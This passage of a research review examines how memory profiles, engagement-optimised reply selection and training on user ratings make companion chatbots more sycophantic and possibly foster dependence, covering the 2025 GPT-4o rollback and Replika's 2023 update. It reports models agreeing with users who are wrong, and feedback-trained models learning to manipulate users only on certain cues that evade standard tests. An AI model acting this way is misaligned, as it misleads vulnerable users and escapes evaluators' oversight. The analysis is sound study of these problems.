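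| Possible reply | Staying home was fine, but he may have been hurt, and a short message would have been kind. | You were right to protect your energy. You don't owe colleagues your evenings. |

The profile contains nothing about the party. It describes the user sympathetically, and the reply takes her side.

### How much a profile changes the replies

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested this with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used GPT 4.1 Mini for whatever they would normally ask a chatbot, sending 90 queries each on average. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged every original poster to be in the wrong, so a reply counted as sycophantic if it did not hint that the user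 had done anything wrong. GPT-4o was used to classify the replies, and its classifications matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

Each model answered the dilemmas with no context, with a student's full chat history, and with a memory profile of up to 20 sentences distilled from that history. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
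|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

With a profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro fully excused the user in roughly 75% of replies, up from 30% without one. GPT 4.1 Mini seems less sensitive, but it already excused the user so often that its rate could rise by only 27 points. Each of the three models that reacted to the profile closed between a half and two thirds of the gap between its rate without a profile and 100%.

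Neither the profile nor the chat histories detectably changed GPT 5.1's agreement. In Llama 4 Scout, the chat histories raised agreement by 25 points, but the profile did not. Jain and colleagues suggest that Llama may be bad at writing profiles, in which case the models may not have had equally good profiles to work from. The chat histories allow a cleaner comparison, since every model received the same text, although the researchers had to drop 38% of them for Llama because it answered with gibberish.

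A larger test from Meta removes the doubt about the profiles. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models the same one-paragraph profiles of synthetic users. Each model then answered a single message written to push it toward agreeing with the user. The full set, SycoDrift, has 3,298 such messages about facts, morals, the user's abilities and work, and the nature of AI.

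The team measured inappropriate agreement, which means validating a claim, preference or self-assessment that calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Agreement with a true claim does not count, so an automated grader factors in whether the claim is, for example, valid, refuted, contested or impossible to check. It sorts each reply into one of seven types, from a strong challenge to explicit validation, and flags replies that fail to challenge a claim that needed it. It matched human judgments on about 92% of the examples the team checked.

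Placing the matching profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The rate rose in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). Some Claude models almost never agreed inappropriately without a profile, so even a rise of a few points could be a large relative increase.

The increase in sycophancy from adding a profile varied widely between models, so it depends on the model's weights as well as the profile. An app company could make its memory feature more or less sycophantic just by switching models. A laboratory cannot infer the size of the increase in its own model from tests of other models.

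Pulipaka and colleagues report much higher rates. Their benchmark has 200 questions that call for an objective answer, each paired with stored memories of the user's beliefs or identity. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was almost 98%, and the best model, GPT-5.2, failed on 59% of the questions.

These results come from a stress test. The researchers used an automated search to find pairs of memories and questions that made models fail, and kept the pairs that also made other models fail. Each model answered every question three times, and a single bad answer counted as a failure. When each question was asked only once, GPT-5.2 failed 36% of the time. The benchmark is useful for comparing models and memory designs, but it doesn't show that 98% of personalized replies are sycophantic.

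The same benchmark tested whether stored memories appear in answers where they are irrelevant, such as a user's schooling in an answer about their health. The median failure rate was 53%. Users might disagree about whether a companion app that brings up old troubles at odd moments is attentive or intrusive, and the benchmark did not measure their reactions.

### Which feature of the memory matters

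A profile makes the prompt longer, gives the model information about the user and often comes with an instruction to personalize. The studies disagree about how much each of these contributes to the profile's effect.

Jain and colleagues found that unrelated text alone raised agreement by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 in GPT 4.1 Mini. In Gemini and GPT 4.1 Mini, these increases were close to those from the students' own chats. Agreement did not depend on how accurately a model inferred the student's personality.

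Bhattacharjee and colleagues found the opposite for length. A long run of questions and answers on mathematics, science and coding slightly reduced inappropriate agreement, by 1.45 points, and a profile of the wrong person changed it little. Pulipaka and colleagues also found that content mattered. When they swapped memories between samples, sycophancy failures fell from 59–100% to 6–42%, depending on the model.

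The choice of questions probably explains part of the disagreement. Both tests in which content mattered used questions written to fit a particular user's beliefs, so the right profile gave the model something specific to endorse. The Reddit dilemmas were unrelated to the students, so the students' profiles could only influence the replies in a more general way, for instance by presenting the user as a reasonable person whose side the model should take.

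The instruction to personalize may also have mattered. In the students' experiment, the profile came with directions to respond on the basis of the user's personality, while the chat history did not, so the 45-point rise in Gemini is the combined effect of the profile and the directions. Researchers could separate the two by supplying the profile without the directions. Bensal and colleagues varied the memory text and the prompt around it separately. On science questions, changing the memory text gave an average sycophancy rate 2.38 times that with the chat history, and changing the prompt gave a rate 1.84 times as high. The app company usually controls both. It can rewrite the instructions in an afternoon, but redesigning what it stores takes longer.

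Extraction can itself do damage because it loses part of the conversation. Bensal and colleagues, who work at the AI company Writer, simulated chats in which a user expresses a misconception and then asks a related question. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without context switched to the wrong answer the user favoured. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when it had the whole chat and 41.2% of the time when it had only the statements extracted by Mem0, a commercial memory system. With two other systems, MemOS and Zep, it switched 34.3% and 18.1% of the time. On science questions, the rates were below 4% with all three systems.

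Mem0 supplied only about 47 tokens (words or pieces of words) of text per moral question. It kept mostly the user's opinion and left out the objections. Across variations of the simulated chats, Mem0's results were similar whether the chatbot had supported the user's mistaken view (a rate of 43.7%) or argued against it (42.1%). When the user admitted the mistake, the rate fell to 6.9%. The same mechanism can also help, since a correct stored opinion led models to fix 72% to 87% of their own wrong moral answers.

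What a companion app stores matters because users often give one-sided accounts of other people. Suppose a user complains about his brother and the chatbot suggests that the brother may have been tired. If the app stores only "brother is selfish", the next conversation starts from the complaint. Bensal and colleagues reduced sycophancy by including the chatbot's messages when extracting memories, or by summarizing the whole exchange.

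Restricting memory also reduces sycophancy, but it removes helpful memories too. When Pulipaka and colleagues passed on only memories that closely resembled the question, sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14%, but failures to make proper use of helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%.

Profiles may also matter less as a conversation goes on. In the Meta test, a profile raised agreement by 6.97 points when it came immediately before the message, but by only 3.87 points when about 32,000 tokens of technical text separated them. Conversation with personal content raised agreement by 1.70 to 2.55 points without any profile, even when the conversation came from a different synthetic user. Deleting a profile would therefore not remove all of the added agreement in a long personal chat.

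### Agreement that comes from training

Models also agree too much without any memory, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for the cause in two kinds of training signal.

Developers often train models on people's choices between replies, and many researchers suspect that this teaches models to flatter because people choose flattering answers. The Meta team graded the replies in three public datasets of such choices for agreeableness. In HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected from paid crowdworkers, the preferred reply was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three datasets.

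Much of this preference was harmless, because people favoured agreement with true claims. But in Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, people often preferred the more agreeable reply even when the claim was doubtful or wrong. For contested moral and interpersonal claims, the more agreeable reply led by 19.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 14.7 in HH-RLHF. For invalid claims of the same kind, it led by 23.4 and 3.4 points, while people in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. The researchers conclude that these uneven results weaken the simple story that people generally reward flattery. However, they did not train a model on these choices, and a model might learn to agree in general from examples in which agreement was usually right.

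The team did train a model on another signal that developers use, scores from a language model that grades replies against written criteria, called a rubric. The team picked 20 values that seemed likely to favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness and empathy, and Claude Opus wrote rubrics for them. The rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A matching rubric for each value rewarded its opposite.

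The team then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, separately with each rubric. At every step the model wrote several replies to a prompt, and the judge gave each reply *i* a score *r*ᵢ. Training made a reply more or less likely according to

*Â*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *μ*) / (*σ* + *ε*)

where *μ* is the average score of the group, *σ* is the spread of the scores and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Because the formula divides by the spread, a small difference in scores can push the model about as hard as a large one. A judge that only slightly prefers agreeable replies could therefore still have a steady influence.

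After 1,000 steps, models trained to emphasize the 20 values agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of cases, compared with 36.93% for models trained on the opposite rubrics, a gap of 2.95 points. The rate was higher with emphasis for all 20 values, and the gap was still growing when training stopped. Twenty values picked at random gave mixed results, so rubrics about good social behaviour do not always have this effect.

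The 2.95 points from rubrics and the 6.97 points from profiles measure different things, so comparing them can't show whether memory matters more than training. The rubric figure is the difference between two opposite kinds of training in one small model; compared with a neutral rubric, the increase was only about 2 points. The profile figure is the average change in 14 finished models, most of them much larger, when software adds a profile paragraph. Both figures also depend on how strong the researchers made the training or the profile. Longer training might have widened the rubric gap, and a vaguer profile might have had a smaller effect.

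The rates without any profile better show how much the model matters. They ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across the 14 models, a far wider spread than the largest effect of adding a profile. Developers' training choices therefore greatly affect how often a model agrees when it should not, even though one set of rubrics moved one small model by only a few points.

### From agreement to dependence

None of these tests measured dependence or followed what happened to a user after a sycophantic reply. To conclude from them that memory fosters dependence, one has to assume that memory makes a chatbot agree more in ordinary use, that users notice or enjoy the agreement, and that it leaves them more distressed without the chatbot or less willing to turn to other people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* supports part of this, since people trusted a sycophantic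 model more and were more willing to return to it. But in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, which assigned memory at random, memory had little effect on attachment.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) was a shorter trial with a similar result. In it, 992 people discussed relationship problems with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some used a chatbot that had summaries of their earlier conversations. Others used one that had a profile written by Gemini 3.1 Pro from a long questionnaire, much like the profiles in the tests of replies. The rest used one with no personal information. People's sense of closeness to the AI changed more with repeated use than with either kind of personalization, but personalization also affected how they sought advice and shared information.

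The trial lasted only five days, and closeness is not the same as dependence. In a pilot study, the Google DeepMind researchers noticed the model escalating the emotional content of some conversations, so they changed its instructions to prevent this. That change may have removed one of the ways a personalized chatbot deepens attachment. The comparison between days is also weaker than the comparison between chatbots, because everyone had all five sessions and only the kind of personalization was randomly assigned.

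Memory could increase sycophancy in tests and still have little effect on attachment in trials for several reasons. One is that the memory in the British trial may not have made the chatbot more sycophantic. The trial's model, Llama 3.1 70B, was one of the 14 in the Meta test, where a profile increased its inappropriate agreement. But the trial's summaries included the advice the chatbot had given, and Bensal and colleagues found that keeping the chatbot's side of a conversation reduces sycophancy. Grading the trial's transcripts with and without memory would show whether memory made the chatbot more sycophantic.

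Occasions for sycophancy may also be rare in a trial. The tests consist entirely of messages that invite inappropriate agreement, while people in a trial talk about many subjects. Suppose one message in 20 contains a claim that needs correcting. If memory raises inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points, it changes about one reply in 290. About half of people who send ten messages a day for 20 days would then never see a reply made more sycophantic by memory. Heavy users of companion apps send far more messages, and people in a bitter dispute or with a false belief about themselves would encounter the problem more often. If this explanation is right, memory should affect those users most, and a trial that averages over everyone could easily miss the effect.

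Or agreement may not be what makes people attached. In the British trial, a warmer manner increased distress at separation, but the steering vector that produced the warmth also increased sycophancy, so the distress can't be attributed to warmth alone. A chatbot can remember that a user's mother is sick, ask kindly about her and still tell him that he treated her badly. If people become just as attached to that chatbot as to one that always takes their side, reducing sycophancy will do little to reduce dependence, even if it is worthwhile for other reasons.

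Stored memory might also matter mostly when a user loses it, an experience some people have compared to a breakup. A trial in which memory works until the last day cannot measure that distress.

One experiment could test most of these explanations. A companion app would randomly give users no memory, its usual memory, or a corrected memory that keeps the chatbot's objections and warns the model not to treat the user's opinions as facts. The experiment would run for several months and measure sycophancy in the actual conversations and users' distress at separation from the chatbot. If the usual memory increased both and the corrected memory increased neither, sycophancy would be the likely route to dependence. If both kinds of memory increased distress equally, the feeling of being known would be a better explanation, and making the chatbot more willing to disagree would not help.

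## Engagement as a goal: reply selection, training signals and notifications

Companies want people to use their chatbots, and they can encourage use through different parts of the product. Chai Research, which runs a companion app, added a program that picks whichever reply seems most likely to keep the user talking. OpenAI trained ChatGPT's model partly on users' ratings. Meta tested chatbots that message users who have gone quiet. Most of the evidence on all three is about how much people use a product, not whether they come to depend on it.

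### Choosing among candidate replies

On Chai's app, people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company made these chatbots more engaging. The model, GPT-J, is small and long outdated, but the experiment is still useful because the researchers changed which replies users saw without changing the model that wrote them.

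The team first trained GPT-J on novels, because training on ordinary conversation had made it bland, and then kept its weights fixed. To find examples of engaging replies, they looked at what users did next instead of paying people to rate replies. One rule counted a reply as engaging if the user went on writing, and another counted it as engaging unless the user pressed the button that asks for a different reply. They took 50 million partial conversations from the app's records.

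With these labels the team trained a second, much smaller model, called a reward model, to estimate

*R*(*r*) = *P*(*y* = 1 | *r*, *c*)

where *r* is a possible reply, *c* is the conversation so far, and *y* is 1 if the reply is engaging. The reward model writes nothing. When a user sends a message, GPT-J produces four different replies, the reward model scores each one, and the app shows only the reply with the highest score.

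Suppose a user writes that her day was fine, and the language model generates four candidate replies. Three are versions of "Glad to hear it", and the fourth is a question about what she is leaving out. People find it hard to leave a question unanswered, so a reward model trained on whether users write back will probably score the fourth reply highest, even though nobody instructed either model to pry.

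Selection of this kind can make a rare type of reply common. If a share *q* of the model's replies are clingy, the chance that at least one of *N* candidates is clingy is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*. With *q* at 5%, that chance is about 19% for four candidates and 34% for eight. If the reward model always scored clingy replies highest, users would see them that often, while a laboratory testing GPT-J alone would correctly report 5%. If the language model never wrote clingy replies, the reward model would have none to select.

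### Chai's experiments on its users

Irvine and colleagues tested the program with A/B tests, which randomly give some users a new version of a product and others the old one. In the main test, they followed at least 10,000 new users in each group for thirty days. Retention is the share of users still chatting on the thirtieth day. The figures below are relative to users whose app had no reward model.

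| The reward model favoured replies after which | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| the user kept writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| the user did not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so a 30.3% improvement would raise retention from, say, 10% to about 13%. The paper is unfinished in places, with an X where some numbers should be. The abstract gives a figure of up to 70% longer conversations, which is higher than any figure in the text or tables.

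The rule that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. Avoiding replies that people rejected barely lengthened conversations but kept about twice as many additional users for a month. Longer sessions evidently do not always lead to lasting use. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) similarly reports that many companion apps have very long sessions but lose many of their users in the long run.

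Another of Chai's experiments was close to the swap test but measured conversation length instead of dependence. The team compared its version of GPT-J with Pygmalion, a version others had trained for conversation, each with and without the reward model that selected replies. Conversations grew 16.4% longer with the switch to Pygmalion, 36.9% longer with the reward model added to Chai's version, and 54.3% longer with both changes, close to the sum of the separate effects. Adding the reward model therefore had more than twice the effect of switching to Pygmalion. However, both models were versions of GPT-J, and a swap between less similar models might have mattered more.

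Parts of the product unrelated to wording also affected use. Conversations became 3% shorter when the team delayed replies by one second and 6% shorter when it delayed them by two. Non-paying users could send at most 70 messages a day, and the distribution of conversation lengths has a visible spike at 70.

These experiments are a poor guide to dependence because of how the team measured conversation length. On one day in October 2022, half of the app's 531,044 conversations had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000. Such extreme values make an average unstable, so the researchers excluded every conversation longer than 100 messages. This is statistically sensible, but it removes the conversations in which someone is most likely to have lost control over their use. Retention has a different weakness, because a person who opens the app for a minute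 on day 30 counts the same as one who stays up all night using it.

### From selecting replies to training the model

Irvine and colleagues also mention a more direct method, proximal policy optimization (PPO). This form of reinforcement learning changes the model's weights so that it writes high-scoring replies in the first place. They chose reply selection because it was quicker to try.

According to its own timeline, Chai Research began selecting among four replies in March 2023 and, by May, had introduced a model trained with PPO to make a chat session less likely to end. It moved to selecting among eight replies that December. It credits two later training methods with raising engagement by 20% in 2024 and 15% in 2025. In November 2025 it began training larger models with the stated goal of increasing revenue and screen time, and it reports that both rose by 25% after it deployed them.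 These figures are promotional, and Chai doesn't explain in the timeline how it measured them, so they are better evidence of what the company was trying to do than of how well it worked.

In March 2023, switching off Chai's reward model would have completely removed the influence of engagement as a goal. By May, that goal was also in the language model's weights, as with Replika's upvotes, so switching off the reward model would no longer have removed it. Testing Chai's product is now harder still because, since late 2023, the company has combined several models trained on different targets within a single conversation, so no single model is responsible for everything the character writes.

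### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told it had potential. More seriously, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

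OpenAI trains such updates with reinforcement learning, which scores the model's replies by combining several reward signals. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Training can push a model towards flattery without anyone rewarding flattery on purpose. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings count for a fifth as much as the main signal, the candid reply has the higher total, 0.88 to 0.78. If they count for half as much, the flattering reply does, 1.05 to 1.00, so training pushes the model towards flattery even though the candid reply still scores higher on the main signal.

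The accounts differ slightly on the cause. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams found a single cause, too much weight on exchanges that users liked. OpenAI's post is more cautious. It suggests that changes to memory and the use of fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have tipped the balance in combination. It also says only that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", which fits the uneven preference for agreement that Meta's researchers found in public data. A shorter post from earlier that week, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

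### Why the tests before release missed it

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update covered mathematics, coding and general chat, and the results looked good. But none of the evaluations it required before a release tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

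The company also gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they liked it. The test was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured user approval, and training had already pushed the model towards replies that users approve of.

Some employees who tried the model by hand told OpenAI that its behaviour felt slightly off, although they did not identify sycophancy as the fault. The company released the update anyway and later said this was "the wrong call".

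Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, report that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure inside the company. The candidate known internally as HH did best in the A/B test. Four employees said that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user. The reporters conclude that OpenAI gave the performance figures more weight than this objection. OpenAI's post lists "usage patterns" among the results the company looks at in such tests, but it doesn't give the numbers or explain how much they counted in this decision.

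This A/B test is the closest public example of a company swapping the model in a general assistant and finding that people returned more. The rest of the product presumably stayed much the same, although the work on memory makes that less certain. If it did, the increase in people returning daily came from the model. But the evidence is what employees recall of the result, and OpenAI has not published its size.

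### Repairing one part while the cause is in another

OpenAI first responded late on Sunday 27 April by adding instructions to the system prompt, which it said quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

For roughly a day, some users had the sycophantic weights with a new system prompt. This could have been a clean test of how well a system prompt can counter a tendency in the weights, but OpenAI published no measurements from it. OpenAI replaced the model anyway, which suggests that it did not consider the new prompt sufficient.

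Restoring the earlier model did not remove the problem either. That version, known as GG, dated from late March, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count it among the sycophantic ones. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained about "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI could have gone back further, but it did not want to lose GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding over its predecessors. A company can turn off notifications separately, but returning to an older model means losing everything else the newer one does better.

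For emotional dependence, GG probably matters more than HH. HH was public for only a few days, which is little time for a lasting need to develop. GG was the default for months, until OpenAI introduced the less validating GPT-5 in August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, some of them fatal. These cases are good reason for concern, but they can't show how many would have happened with a less agreeable model, or whether memory or long hours of use contributed. GPT-4o stayed available to some users until February 2026, when OpenAI planned to retire it (Fortune, 2026).

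### What models can learn from approval

The April update was an accident that users noticed within hours, but training on approval could also have effects that are harder to see. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports that models trained to win good feedback can learn to manipulate users to get it. Some of these models behaved badly only in response to certain cues, so standard evaluations could miss the problem. The researchers compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model, except that here no one intended it.

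This complicates the rule that a tendency in the weights should show up in any product. A model might behave well with the cheerful, anonymous users in a laboratory's test but badly with someone who seems lonely or easily persuaded, which it could infer from stored memory. The tendency would be in the weights, but only a test with realistic users and profiles would reveal it.

Users' approval, such as upvotes on Replika, can also sustain ordinary sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than people did. It argues that developers have little incentive to curb sycophancy because it increases engagement. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimized for people's well-being, says that if people reward affirmation, a model may stop distinguishing between comforting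 someone and agreeing with them.

OpenAI made GPT-5 less validating while competing for the same users, so the incentive does not by itself determine how a chatbot behaves. But in October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Gretchen Krueger, a former OpenAI policy researcher, told the reporters that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm had been foreseen.

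### Messages that start the conversation

A model does nothing until software runs it. So when a chatbot messages a user first, something outside the model determined when to send the message and to whom, even if the model wrote the text.

Meta's tests make this division unusually clear. SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025) was one of several reports that summer about chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram that would follow up on earlier conversations. The reports were based on documents Business Insider had seen. According to the documents, which Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* quotes, the follow-ups would provide value for users but also improve "re-engagement and user retention".

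BusinessGhana's *Meta has found another way to keep you engaged* reports that Meta confirmed the test and described its limits. A chatbot may follow up only within 14 days after a user starts a conversation, and only if the user has sent it at least five messages in that time. If the user ignores the first follow-up, the chatbot sends no more. Ordinary software can apply these rules without a language model. The wording comes from the chatbots, and Meta was working with a contractor, Alignerr, to train them to write such messages. Meta could therefore halve the number of messages without retraining the chatbots, or make the messages less personal without changing when they go out.

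Sometimes an app may not need a model to write its messages either. In Scientific American, Boine, who signed up for Replika to see what it was like, recalls a message that arrived two minutes after she downloaded the app: "I miss you. Can I send you a selfie?" She and the character had no history that could have prompted this, so Replika could have sent the same message to every new user.

*Playing Games with My Heart* audits five popular companion apps and describes more fully how they bring people back. Linky and Paradot give users in-app currency for turning on notifications, and both, like Replika, reward the first visit of each day. Linky sends large numbers of unsolicited messages, and because its users can also message each other, they can't always tell whether a notification comes from a person or a character. Replika keeps a "diary" of what the character supposedly did while the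 user was away.

The auditors also tried to identify the source of these human-like features. Of 171 instances in which an app presented a character as human-like, they traced 84 to text from the model and 67 to the design of the interface. They could not assign the other 20. These figures cover only what a few researchers saw as new users, and they don't measure how strongly each instance affects people. Still, a model that wrote less like a person would probably remove only part of the impression that someone is waiting for the user.

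Users experience a message's timing and wording together. People interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* said their companions sometimes wrote first, and one reasoned that a companion invested in the relationship might be more afraid of being ignored. Another told his companion that he was tired of studying. It replied that it now wondered whether he would stop talking to it once life got better, and he immediately asked what it meant. If a message like that arrived as a notification, the user might think the companion missed him, when a scheduling rule had triggered the message.

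There is little public evidence on how notifications affect people. The reports on Meta's test give no results, and the auditors did not study users' reactions. Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Chatbots and Addiction* covers research that lists notifications among four possible pathways to addiction. The case for two of the others, unpredictable replies and text that appears word by word, relies on a comparison with slot machines. Such comparisons suggest what to test but don't show how large any effect is.

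A company could measure the effect with four randomly assigned groups. Two would receive notifications and two would not. In each pair, the character would express longing to one group and write plainly to the other, in the chat and in any notifications. If notifications increased users' distress at separation by the same amount whatever the wording, the decision to send them would be the cause. If notifications increased distress only when the character expressed longing, the effect would depend on both the notifications and the wording.

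### Whether returning shows value or dependence

Companies reasonably answer that people come back to things they find useful. OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement", and its spokesperson Hannah Wong told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company watches whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful to them. Meta's spokesperson defended follow-up messages as a way for people to keep exploring topics that interest them.

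Chai's data partly support this answer. When Chai showed fewer replies of the kind that users rejected, more users stayed for a month, but their conversations barely got longer. They seem more likely to have stayed because the product was better than because they couldn't stop using it. A lonely person who talks to a chatbot every evening may also be getting real comfort from it.

But comfort and need both raise a return rate, so the rate can't be used to tell them apart. Averages can also hide the people at risk. Suppose 100 users each send 20 messages a day, and a product change leads two of them to send 120 while the rest carry on as before. Average use rises by 10%, the same as if everyone had sent two more messages.

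Whiting and Ockner, the founders of a small chatbot, saw this kind of difference when they looked beyond the totals. Platformer's *These founders realized their bot was unsafe — and actually shut it down* reports that they meant to entertain people, but noticed among thousands of incoming messages that many users were suffering and a few were chatting incessantly. They closed the service, though a growing company might have welcomed the heavy use.

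OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction would help with flattery that people enjoy at first and later regret. It is less certain to help with dependence, since someone who has stopped seeing friends may sincerely say they are very satisfied with the chatbot that replaced those friends.

Better evidence would come from asking people how much they want to use a chatbot and then measuring how much they use it. Someone who plans on twenty minutes a day and regularly spends three hours has lost some control, whereas someone who plans on three hours may simply like it. A company could also offer a random half of its users an easy way to mute notifications. If many accepted and were glad afterwards, their earlier visits were a poor sign of how much they valued the chatbot. Asking some volunteers to go without the chatbot for a week would show whether they just miss it or become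 distressed and unable to stay away.

Measuring these outcomes against a comparison group would also show which product change caused the difference. Chai already followed groups of 10,000 people for thirty days to see whether they came back. Asking the same groups a few questions about distress, control and time with other people would have begun to show why they did.

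## Replika in 2023 and GPT-4o in 2025 and 2026: what users missed after a change

In February 2023, Replika stopped its companions from taking part in erotic role-play. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Some users grieved after each change. Their grief is fairly good evidence of what they were attached to, but much weaker evidence of what caused the attachment.

### Replika removes erotic role-play

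Replika came out in 2017. By 2023, basic conversation with its companions was free. For $19.99 a month, or $299.99 for life, subscribers could make the companion a partner or spouse instead of a friend, talk to it by voice and have sexual conversations with it. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that roughly half of users were in a romantic relationship with their companion.

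On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content in the app. The company had 20 days to comply or risk a fine. It strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for users everywhere, without warning them. Companions that had flirted with users now replied "let's change the subject". Users on Reddit described heartbreak and sexual rejection, and moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, the company let people who had joined before February return to their original companions, with erotic role-play restored.

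The avatar, the name and the account apparently stayed the same, but it isn't clear from outside which part Replika changed. The app already had a classifier that recognised romantic messages, so the company could have blocked sexual replies without changing any model's weights. De Freitas and colleagues note that the company may have adjusted its filters several times after the first change. They also cite free users who reported that their companions' personalities had changed, although these users never had erotic role-play. Either the update affected more than the paid feature, or news of it led people to see a change in ordinary replies.

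### Grief in Reddit posts

De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from January and February 2023, written by 3,784 people in Reddit communities with "replika" in their names. They treated posts from 3 February onwards as post-update. They used two language classifiers to label each post's tone and emotion.

After the update, negative posts in these communities rose from about 23 to 141 a day, and positive posts rose from about 24 to 60. The researchers found no such shift in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor updates in general explain the change. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts. Posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321.

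Two of the researchers also read 100 posts that the classifier had labelled as sad. Of these, 60 linked the sadness to changes in the companion and 40 to losing the companion altogether. The companions still existed and answered, so people who wrote of losing theirs evidently meant that it was no longer the same one.

These figures compare posts rather than people. Posts quadrupled from 93 a day to 374, and complaints from people who rarely posted before could have made the forum more negative even if nobody's mental health had changed. The 3,784 writers were only about 0.15% of Replika's 2.5 million active users. The regulator's order came on the date the researchers used for the update, so some of the fear in the posts may have been about whether the app would survive.

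A survey by the same team helps separate grief from annoyance. The team asked 120 Replika users to imagine that various things had ceased to exist. On a 100-point scale, users expected to be about as disappointed by losing Replika (74.9) as by losing a favourite app (75.4). But they expected to mourn Replika (64.0) much more than a favourite brand (46.6), though less than a pet (74.8). Few people would call someone dependent on a dog just because they would mourn it, so mourning alone does not show emotional dependence.

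### Whether the companion is still the same one

De Freitas and colleagues attribute the grief to what they call identity discontinuity, the sense that the companion is no longer the one the user knew. They didn't measure this sense during the real update, but asked 320 users of various companion apps to imagine an update. In the version each user was randomly assigned, the companion either stayed the same or turned cold and rejected attempts to spend time together. Half of each group also read that they could return to the original companion. The table shows how much people expected to mourn, on a scale from 0 to 100.

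| Imagined update | No way back | Option to return to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion turns cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

Coldness raised expected mourning by 42 points when people could not return to the earlier version and by 23 points when they could. Having the option to return slightly increased mourning among people whose companion had not changed, perhaps because it made them suspect a hidden difference.

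People who imagined a cold companion also agreed more strongly that it had lost its identity, and in the researchers' statistical model, that belief accounted for much of the mourning. The experiment supports this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers randomly assigned only the coldness, not the belief. Participants also answered the questions about identity and mourning on the same page, so someone upset by the scenario may have agreed with both.

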